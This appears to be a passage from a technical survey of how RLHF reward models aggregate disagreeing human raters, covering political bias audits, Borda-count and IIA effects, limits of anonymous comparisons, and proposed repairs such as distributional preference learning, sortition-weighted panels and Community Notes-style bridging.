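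The match depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order, and this weakness in the method could affect both results. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the answers in the same order but lowers the match from 0.81 to 0.67. A reward model with a narrow range of scores produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble the opinions of any evenly divided group. Such a group can therefore match well because its members disagree with each other rather than because the reward model favors their views.

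In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined reward scores directly rather than percentages. They had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some names of social groups, such as "homosexuals", scored near the bottom. They also compared the models' scores with rankings from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th in the volunteers' choices and 6,591st on average in the models' scores.

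These low scores seem to penalize any mention of a group and don't necessarily reflect hostility to it. In a search for longer answers, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing ever and to the one about the worst. A model that simply rated the group as bad would have given the word a high score as an answer to the second question.

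Christian and colleagues suspect that group names often appear in the rejected answers in safety data. If so, raters would have taught the models to penalize the names by rejecting hateful answers, even if the raters felt no group loyalty. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Asking for the worst thing ever instead of the best did not simply reverse the scores. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many words scored badly on both. Low scores on both can be consistent, because a fragment of computer code, for example, is a poor answer to either question. The models generally distinguished more finely among positive words when the question was about the best thing, and half of them distinguished more finely among negative words when it was about the worst. Developers usually ask raters only which answer is better, so they may learn less about differences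 between bad answers.

### Raters or pretraining

Neither audit can show whether these patterns come from the raters, because neither compared reward models that differed only in who supplied the feedback. The patterns may instead come from earlier training, since a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on other text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed over about the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped shrinking. With more than 100,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap between Llama and Gemma became much smaller,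 but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

The raters' choices were the same in each case, so they can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that pretraining shapes a reward model's values, though the experiment was about freedom and love, not party loyalty.

Political leanings also seem to arise early in training. On eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in models' training data and those the models expressed. Most of the models already expressed these positions before preference training. The leftward slant that Americans perceived may therefore have little to do with left-leaning raters, although a correlation can't show how much each stage of training contributed.

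Raters' opinions might still reach a model through feedback on conversations unrelated to politics. In one small experiment, researchers used DPO to train four copies of a language model on PRISM's free-choice conversations, each with about 600 comparisons from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. They then compared the models' answers to survey questions with each country's known opinions. No model reliably matched the country of its own raters better than the others. All four came closest to American and British opinion, including those trained on Chilean and Mexican choices.

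The American and British versions did pick up slightly different styles. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a program built to tell their answers apart was right only 53% of the time. The experiment was too small to rule out a transfer of opinions, because its language model was tiny and its 600 comparisons were less than a hundredth of the number it took to shrink the gap between Llama and Gemma.

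## What a pooled reward model learns under each account

When raters' disagreements do reach the feedback, their effect on the scores depends on why the raters disagree. Developers fit a pooled reward model to all raters' judgments together, with no information about who gave them, so the scores depend only on how often each answer won. Three small examples, one for each account of choice, show the resulting scores. In each example, every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, and there are enough clicks to make the effect of chance negligible.

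### Raters with fixed positions

Suppose a question about immigration has three possible answers, at positions −1 (left), 0 (middle) and +1 (right). The ideal point is −1 for 72% of raters and +1 for the other 28%, and a rater's utility for an answer is minus the squared distance between the answer and their ideal point. A left-wing rater then values the three answers at 0, −1 and −4, and a right-wing rater values them at −4, −1 and 0.

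The middle answer has the highest average utility, but a different answer wins on clicks. The middle answer is worth −1 to everyone, while the left answer averages 0.72 × 0 + 0.28 × (−4) = −1.12 and the right answer averages −2.88.

| Comparison | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | All raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left beats middle | 73% | 5% | 54% | 51% |
| Left beats right | 98% | 2% | 71% | 74% |
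| Middle beats right | 95% | 27% | 76% | 73% |

If developers collect the same number of clicks on each pair, the left answer's expected wins are 0.54 + 0.71 = 1.25, compared with 0.46 + 0.76 = 1.22 for the middle answer and 0.53 for the right one. The fitted scores are 1.05, 1.01 and 0 respectively, so the reward model ranks the left answer first. Its lead is small, but if a system starts out giving all three answers equally often and the penalty is very weak (β = 0.01), it would end up giving the left answer almost 80 times as often as the middle one.

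Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. The left answer is the favorite of 72% of raters, so it beats each of the others in a majority vote. But a developer who wants the highest average utility has trained the system toward the wrong answer.

The clicks do show that the formula is wrong here. Given the first and last rows of the table, it implies that left should beat right 79% of the time, but left wins only 71% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three results. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted scores are then the closest compromise, in the sense that they minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

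### Raters who respond to a group label

Now suppose everyone rates the content of answer B 0.5 higher than that of answer A. A also carries a group's label, which raises its appeal by 1 for members of the group and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Members pick B with probability σ(0.5 − 1), or 38%, and others with probability σ(0.5 + 1), or 82%.

If the two groups are equally large, B wins 60% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.40, close to the true difference in content, because the two reactions to the label almost cancel out. But if 80% of raters are members, B wins only 47% and A leads by 0.14, even though nobody thinks A's content is better. A scores higher than B once members make up more than 72% of the raters.

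The reward model is roughly right about what these raters prefer, since A's average utility is also higher by 0.1 if the label counts as part of its value. It is wrong about which answer has better content, and it may be wrong about what the public prefers if the dominant group among the raters is a minority among the system's users.

Hiding the label restores the gap of 0.5 for any mix of raters, but this works only if the label is separate from the text. A word such as "undocumented" is part of the text itself.

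A shift of 1 is also large compared with the shift of about 0.28 from the human-author label in Haverals and Martin's experiment. A shift of 0.28 couldn't overturn a lead of 0.5 even if every rater favored that label. Group labels are therefore most likely to decide the order when two answers are about equally good.

### Raters who guess

In the last example, 60% of raters prefer A by 1 and the other 40% have no opinion and pick at random. A wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 64% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.57 instead of 1. Random answers favor neither side, so they can shrink the gap but never reverse it. With β = 0.2, the trained system would give A about 95% of the time instead of 99%.

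Constructed preferences are more dangerous than pure guessing. If the 40% all pick the longer answer because its length catches their eye, and B is longer, A wins only 44% of comparisons and the reward model ranks B first.

### Why the number of wins decides the order

In the spatial example, the left answer came first because it had the most wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the same rule holds in general. They study hidden context, anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model's scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. The term comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter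 ranks lower.

The reason is that at the lowest possible loss, the wins that the model predicts for each answer must equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ P(A beats X),

where X runs over the other answers. The left side grows with r(A), so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, apart from some unusual distributions, this order matches average utility if each person's deviation from the average is drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. This condition would be plausible for random error, but it fails in the spatial example, where everyone values the middle answer equally while people disagree about the value of the left one.

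They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that gives college admissions advice. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving the grant out helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a lot, but a reward model trained on everyone's clicks favors leaving it out because most users do.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why strong preferences have so little effect. In a version of their example, 70% of raters prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10. B's average utility is 2.3 higher, but A wins 51% of comparisons. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would barely change A's share, because those raters already pick B almost every time.

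Under simplifying assumptions, the standard fit weights a rater's preferences by the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of answers, where p is the probability that the rater picks a given answer in the pair. A rater who chooses 73 to 27 gets a weight of 0.20, while one who chooses 98 to 2 gets 0.02. The raters who choose most consistently therefore have the least influence relative to how much they care.

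This can favor a compromise as well as defeat one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Here the neglected strong feeling is users' enthusiasm for their favorite length, whereas in the spatial example it was a minority's dislike of the left answer.

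Raters can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. In the spatial example, right-wing raters could pretend to prefer the middle answer whenever they compared it with the right one. The middle answer's expected wins would rise from 1.22 to 1.43, and it would overtake the left answer, which these raters like least. Only raters who care about the outcome would have a reason to do this.

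All these criticisms treat average utility as the right target. Shirali and colleagues defend that choice for a developer who must train one system for everyone. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave its clicks unchanged, but it could change the answer chosen by a rule such as "maximize the score of the worst-off group." They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

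That argument still requires a common unit for comparing people. In these models, the unit is how consistently someone chooses, so a careful rater appears to care more than a distracted one with the same feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous, since a small group with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

### How other answers change the ranking

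An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the spatial example, the left answer beats the middle one head to head, but the middle answer does better than the left one against right-wing answers. If right-wing answers make up more than about 45% of the answers that developers sample for comparison, the middle answer ranks first, even though the raters' preferences and the average utilities haven't changed.

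Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each political group valued each possible answer, and calculated Borda counts. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to alter the ranking. These results were calculated from survey responses, not measured on trained reward models, but they show that ordinary disagreement is enough to make the ranking depend on how often each answer is sampled.

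A Borda count lacks what social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that the order of two options not depend on which other options are available. In models of how people choose, the same name refers to the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio of the first two options' chances of being picked. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to longer lists in the usual way, makes this assumption.

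*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly the formula fits text. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a chatbot guesses a person's favorite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. If "feline" is added, the formula gives each word a third, even though adding a synonym for "cat" doesn't change anyone's favorite pet. "Dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should share the other half.

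Raters who choose by side are likely to break this assumption too. Xu and colleagues describe a world of liberals and conservatives in which each person is happy with any commentary from their own side and sees no value in commentary from the other. Adding a second liberal answer then takes votes from the first liberal answer and none from the conservative one.

Xu and colleagues' experiment used one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, both older OpenAI models. A large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's answers, but the trained reward model scored GPT-3.5's higher. For example, if 70% of raters want a GPT-4 answer and split evenly among the three, each gets about 23% of the votes, while GPT-3.5's gets 30%. Xu and colleagues grant that the problem is much less pronounced with ordinary pairs, where similar answers can't split the vote in this way.

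### What clicks cannot reveal

A better formula can't solve the problem if the comparisons lack the necessary information. In the example where A wins 51% of comparisons, B has the higher average utility. But the same 51% would result if every rater preferred A by 0.05, and then A would have the higher average. No method can distinguish these two populations using only anonymous comparisons of that pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't always identify the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry.

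Paired comparisons also don't reveal what types of rater there are. Raheja and Pochhi report that developers would need rankings of at least three answers to learn this, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes work calling for richer feedback, such as judgments on three answers at a time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous clicks leave open. For each pair of answers, they define three quantities:

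- μ, the average preference, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an even split
- τ, the lasting disagreement, which is the variance between raters in how they lean
- α, the share of responses that would be "neither" if the interface allowed it

They assume that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose. The clicks then determine μ, but τ and α can take any values that satisfy

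α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If A wins 60% of comparisons, μ is 0.2, so α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. As many as 80% of raters could have no preference if the other 20% firmly favor A.

Asking the same rater twice reveals τ, because the rate at which two raters disagree exceeds the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice by τ/2. Letting raters say they have no preference reveals α. These checks give the following results for the three examples.

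| Measurement | Fixed positions (left vs. middle) | Group label (equal groups) | 40% guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer's share | 54% | 60% | 64% |
| Two different raters disagree | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| One rater disagrees with their earlier choice | 31% | 38% | 44% |
| Raters who would say "no preference" | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Leading answer's share with any label hidden | 54% | 62% | 64% |

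The leading answer's share is almost no help in identifying which example produced it. Asking the same raters again distinguishes lasting disagreement from guessing, because guessers disagree with themselves about as often as with each other. But it doesn't distinguish fixed positions from group loyalty, because both last. To tell those two apart, a developer has to hide the label. In the label example, two different raters then disagree 47% of the time, exactly as often as one rater disagrees with themselves over time. The raters with fixed positions remain as divided as before.

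These checks also depend on assumptions about raters. Saravanan and colleagues treat a rater's repeated choices as independent of each other and driven by the same underlying leaning. A rater who remembers the first choice and repeats it would seem to have a more settled preference than they do. The researchers' experiments use only data they simulated to match the theory.

Forced choice can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether AI answers were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each question. On 79% of 107 questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that answers can be valid within different cultural or practical frames. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced two or more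 such answers on about 80% of questions. The study shows that people often find several answers good enough, which choosing A over B can't express, but it doesn't show that culture is the reason.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can get in terms of distortion, the highest average utility a system could achieve divided by the average utility the trained system achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter k sets how closely raters' choices follow them. With k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. At this k, if each rater makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about 2.5 for some population.

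For large k, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as this minimum. That worst case can grow exponentially with k when developers limit how far the system may move from its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. It is designed to find a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. But it wouldn't help in the spatial example, because the left answer beats both of the others.

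Typical losses seem much smaller than the worst case. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user with different preferences for response length and used them to relabel Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. An ordinary reward model agreed with the users' average score on 89.6% of test comparisons. A model trained only on comparisons where all three types agreed reached 93.9%. The simulated users disagreed only about length, though, which a reward model can easily learn to recognize. Political disagreements could cause larger or smaller losses.

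### Repairs, and identity that changes with the context

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the single score, most of which treat the differences between raters as fixed. But group loyalty may depend on what is on a rater's mind. Suppose the label in the earlier example matters only on days when politics is in the news, which is half the time. A member of the group picks B 38% of the time on those days and 62% on the others, for an average of 50%. A reward model fitted to this person alone would score A and B equally, although the person isn't indifferent on any day.

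Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces each answer's score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean m and a variance s², and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s²(A) + s²(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A large variance suggests that something outside the text affects the judgments.

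They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had therefore picked up the difference in instructions without being told about it. Scoring answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model safer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, requests designed to get around a system's safeguards. The best cautious version did so for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

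This repair doesn't require fixed differences between people, since a changing context also widens the range. But a wide range could come from group loyalty, different positions or guessing, and its width doesn't show which. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent, although one person judges both. Two left-wing answers that differ only by a spelling mistake might each have a wide range, so the model would tend to predict nearly even odds even if everyone prefers the correct spelling. On political questions, scoring answers by the low end of their range would favor those that offend nobody. In the spatial example, that happens to be the middle answer, which is also best on average.

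*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a small set of weighted reward functions to reproduce the split among raters directly. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A above B. The number of functions needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the number of raters. The developer can then train a system for each function and show users several answers, let them pick a viewpoint, or choose a system at random for each request.

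The paper describes human preferences as fluid and dependent on context, and the method can represent a rater whose preferences match one function on immigration and another on recipes. It can't adjust for the day's news unless the news appears in the text, and it learns reactions to labels as faithfully as reactions to content. It also assumes that every rater has a definite preference. In the guessing example, 36% of clicks go to B, so functions with 36% of the weight would score B higher, and the method would represent guesses as a minority viewpoint.

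The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues keeps a single score but changes the loss so that it depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair, not on the size of that majority. They prove that this ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. They tested it on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from survey answers. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human feedback.

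The sign estimator suits the guessing example, because random answers don't change which side has the majority. It still ranks the left answer first in the spatial example, where the 72 to 28 split is not symmetric, and ranks A first when 80% of raters belong to A's group. It doesn't require individuals to be consistent, because it doesn't track each rater's answers from one click to the next. But if the news reminds most raters of their group at the same time, the ranking will reflect the majority on that day.

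*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims for proportionality instead of the best average. Its method uses paired comparisons to work out which population shares are possible for the different preferences, then trains a system to reflect those shares. Proportionality protects minorities, but it can lower average utility. In the spatial example, a system that gave the left answer 72% of the time and the right answer 28% of the time would have an average utility of −1.61, compared with −1.00 for always giving the middle answer. The method also assumes there is a true distribution of preferences to match. If group loyalty comes and goes, the shares depend on when the developer collected the clicks.

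When developers know who gave each judgment, they can estimate each person's or group's scores separately and average them. Shirali and colleagues recommend this as a practical solution, and it would correctly choose the middle answer in the spatial example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to maximize average welfare while also limiting the harm to any person or group. Both methods assume that a person's scores stay the same, so they would treat the group member above as indifferent. They also need enough data from each person, and Eldagla and colleagues gained nothing from personal scores even with hundreds of comparisons per person.

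Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, get around the identification problem by recording how long each choice takes, without having to identify individual raters. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger, so quick choices indicate strong preferences. In the example where 30% of raters prefer B by 10, their speed would indicate how strong that preference is. If all raters share the same threshold, the method recovers the average preference even when each person makes only one choice.

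Echenique and colleagues tested this method on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later payments, which take much less reading than two AI answers. Bored raters could distort the results, because someone who clicks at once without reading would look like a person with a strong preference. A partisan who rejects an answer on seeing the word "illegal" could also distort them, because a fast choice shows how strongly a rater reacts but not whether they are reacting to the content or to the side it seems to come from.

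## What each account implies for collecting feedback

If developers knew why raters choose as they do, they would collect feedback differently under each account.

| | Fixed positions | Group identity | Preferences formed while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People from across the range of opinion on each disputed topic | Members of each group, in proportion to the system's users | People who know or care about the topic |
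| What to show | Answers at several positions, including the middle | The same content with and without group cues | The same pair again, in another order and wording |
| What to ask | Which answer is closer to what you want? | Which answer has better content, and separately, which do you prefer? | A question about one specific quality, with a "no preference" option |
| What to record | Who the rater is and where they stand on the topic | The rater's groups and the cues in each answer | The rater's earlier choices, and the order, wording and date |
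| How to combine answers | Estimate scores for each person or group, then average them | Estimate the effect of the cue, then decide whether to count it | Average over contexts and give unstable choices less weight |

Which column is right probably depends on the topic, and developers can't know it in advance. They could keep most of these options open by storing an anonymous rater number, the date and the exact layout with every click, which takes little effort. Recording raters' party or religion is more sensitive because someone could misuse that personal information.

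### Rater groups, scales and disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices together in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. An unfiltered AI model wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, and about three people rated each answer.

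Conservatives and liberals clearly differed on two of the five qualities, emotional awareness and sensitivity. The paper describes conservatives' ratings as about 27% higher, a figure that refers to odds. If 50% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. Raters also disagreed a lot with members of their own group. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

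Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven small open models on each group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, so a modest difference between groups can affect how a trained model answers. But the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers, and its scores may fit liberals' idea of emotional awareness better than conservatives'. They didn't ask conservatives whether they preferred the models trained on their own ratings, and they might have.

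The researchers also compared ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
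| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information that developers should preserve. However, averaging the ratings, which erases disagreement, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Keeping every rating also produced more training examples than taking the most common one, while requiring full agreement produced fewer than either. With about three raters and five possible ratings, ties must have been frequent, and the researchers broke them at random. That would explain why training on the most common rating worked hardly better than training on a single rater's.

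The experiment is good evidence against throwing ratings away, but it doesn't show that minority views made the models safer. We would expect the same results if raters had the same underlying preferences and their ratings contained a lot of random error. The comparison of scales has a similar problem, because raters used only the five-point scale. The shorter scales came from merging those ratings, and the two-point version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data.

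### A representative panel or a reweighted crowd

Developers who already have feedback from an unbalanced pool can try to correct for the imbalance. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared two corrections on the PRISM data. The first drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters by sortition, the quota-based lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The quotas approximated the American adult population on seven traits, including age, education and religion. The second kept all the raters but weighted each one by their chance of selection for the panel.

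Suppose a pool has 80 young raters and 20 old ones, and a panel of 20 must be half young and half old. Each young rater has a 12.5% chance of selection and each old rater a 50% chance. Reweighting by these chances therefore gives each old rater four times as much influence as each young one. If 30% of the young and 70% of the old prefer A, then 38% of the original pool prefers A, but A's support rises to 50% after reweighting.

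Sana and colleagues used each version of the data to train Llama models. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The largest model trained on the panel's feedback beat the one trained on everyone's feedback 61.8% of the time. The reweighted version beat the model trained on everyone's feedback only 52.0% of the time. The researchers see this as support for ensuring representation when collecting feedback instead of correcting for a lack of it later.

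Their own algebra makes that conclusion doubtful. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss, πᵢ that rater's chance of selection and k the size of the panel. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, the panel's loss is

(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ,

which is exactly the reweighted loss. So the two methods represent the same public on average, and differ only in which panel the lottery happens to draw. In the example above, A's support averages 50% across panels, but a single panel could easily have 40% or 60%. Sana and colleagues trained on one panel, so its advantage may be luck. Both methods also correct the data after collection, because PRISM's raters had already given their feedback.

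The number of passes through the data also differed, because every model received the same number of updates. Training went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and the full set of 57,750 only twice. When the researchers shortened training on the panel, the ranking of methods stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, so the extra repetition probably isn't the main cause.

Quotas also balance only the traits they cover. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and the quotas didn't include political party. A panel could match the country's mix of ages and education levels and still contain far too many Democrats, which is a serious problem if raters' choices depend on their party.

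### Blind, repeated and reworded comparisons

Hiding the source of each answer doesn't remove cues in the text itself. To reduce their effect, a developer could have an AI system write each answer in two versions, one with "undocumented" and one with "illegal", and show them to different raters. Averaging the results would largely cancel the effect of the word. This requires twice as many texts and leaves half as many clicks on each. Rewording can also accidentally change the content, as may have happened with the nuclear reactor requests in PluriHarms.

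Blind comparison also hides whatever raters could learn about a vague answer from its label. If users will see labels, a developer who wants to predict how they will react has to show raters the labels too.

Developers can measure how reliable raters are by repeating a small share of comparisons. If raters give the same answer 68% of the time, 400 repeats measure that rate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 400 is less than half a percent of a data set with 100,000 comparisons. Explaining the 68% requires more repeats from each rater. It could mean that every rater chooses their preferred answer 80% of the time, or that 36% of raters always choose the same answer and the rest guess. These two cases would produce the same results until raters had judged the same pair four times. The share of raters who gave the same answer all four times would then differ by only three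 points, but the share who split three to one would be about 44% in the first case and 32% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that second difference, a developer would need about 140 sets of four answers.

Repeats should also be days apart so that raters don't answer from memory. Many raters won't come back that often, as Keswani and colleagues found in the kidney study.

### Teaching raters to answer as the formula assumes

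Most of these practices try to fit data collection to the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit a formula. They used a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses one point, each coin earns one point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned the rules and then compared pairs of short clips.

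The study considered two main formulas for how people choose between clips. Under the points formula, people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. Under the decision formula, they prefer the clip that comes closer to the best possible play.

Suppose the destination is 10 moves away. In the coin clip, the vehicle makes five moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, for −2 points. In the direct clip, it makes five moves toward the destination, for −5 points, so the points formula favors the coin clip. But after the coin clip, the vehicle would need 15 more moves to reach the destination and would finish with 33 points, compared with 40 after the direct clip. The decision formula therefore favors the direct clip.

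| What the researchers changed | People per condition | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score under one of the formulas | 39 to 43 | Clear shift toward whichever formula they used |
| Taught people to calculate the score themselves | 10 | Clear shift toward either formula, but only toward the points formula in a new game |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shifts, clear only for the points formula |

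The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. Rewording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage one way of choosing clearly shifted people's choices toward a different one. Teaching people a formula can also tire them. Those who learned the decision formula and then a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the points formula, which may be why the decision-formula group's choices didn't change.

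In most conditions, reward functions learned from the altered choices led to near-perfect play more often than those learned from ordinary choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods affect how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible in the game, because the researchers told everyone how many points each event was worth and could check whether the choices reflected those point values.

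Nobody can make the same check for an answer on immigration. Suppose a developer teaches raters to place two answers on a left–right scale and pick the nearer one. Even raters with no settled view would then produce neat spatial data, and a spatial model would fit it well because of the training. The developer could partly check for this by asking the same raters a week later, without instructions, which answer they would rather receive. If the trained choices predict these later preferences better than choices made without the training do, the training probably helped raters express a preference they already had; otherwise, it may have created one.

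Asking raters a more specific question is less worrying than training them in a formula. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer do you prefer?" are different questions, and someone can answer both sincerely. The paper treats raters' judgments as survey measurements instead of direct observations of stable preferences. It also cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. Some raters therefore seem to care about the outcome, contrary to a purely expressive account.

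### Scoring agreement between opposing camps

Developers can also change how they combine ratings. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note written by a user only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for predicting how rater u will rate note n:

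predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The algorithm infers a position for the rater, f_u, and one for the note, f_n, from the ratings. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

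Suppose ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. Ninety raters are on the left, at −1, and 10 are on the right, at +1.

| | Left average | Right average | Overall average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Note Q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

P has the higher average, but only Q reaches 0.40. The product of positions accounts for the whole gap between the camps' ratings of P, so i_n depends on the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, not on how many raters each camp has. This example leaves out a penalty that pulls the terms toward zero and is five times as heavy on i_u and i_n as on the positions. Because of this difference, the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and i_n rises mainly when opposing camps agree.

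According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also rejects notes whose position is too extreme, filters out unhelpful raters and requires a minimum of net helpful ratings. It represents each position with a single number to avoid overfitting. But a single left–right scale misses most of the variation in people's opinions, so even when left and right agree about a note, other people may disagree for reasons the scale doesn't capture.

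Bridging suits the identity account best. The earlier formula for a loyal rater, u(A) = v(A) + k × g × s(A), has the same structure as the Community Notes formula, where i_n represents content and the product represents loyalty. When 80% of raters belonged to A's group, the pooled reward model ranked A first, although everyone thought B had better content. A version of the Community Notes formula adapted to comparisons could rank B first.

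If raters choose by closeness, bridging favors the middle. Multiplying out −(x − a)² puts 2xa into the product and −a² into i_n, so an answer far from the center loses points however good its arguments are. In the earlier immigration example, each camp values the middle answer at −1, while the left answer is worth 0 to one camp and −4 to the other, for a midpoint of −2. The middle answer would therefore win. It would still win if 95% of raters were on the left, even though the left answer's average utility would then be −0.2, compared with −1 for the middle one. Bridging protects a small camp, but the large camp can lose more in total than the small one gains.

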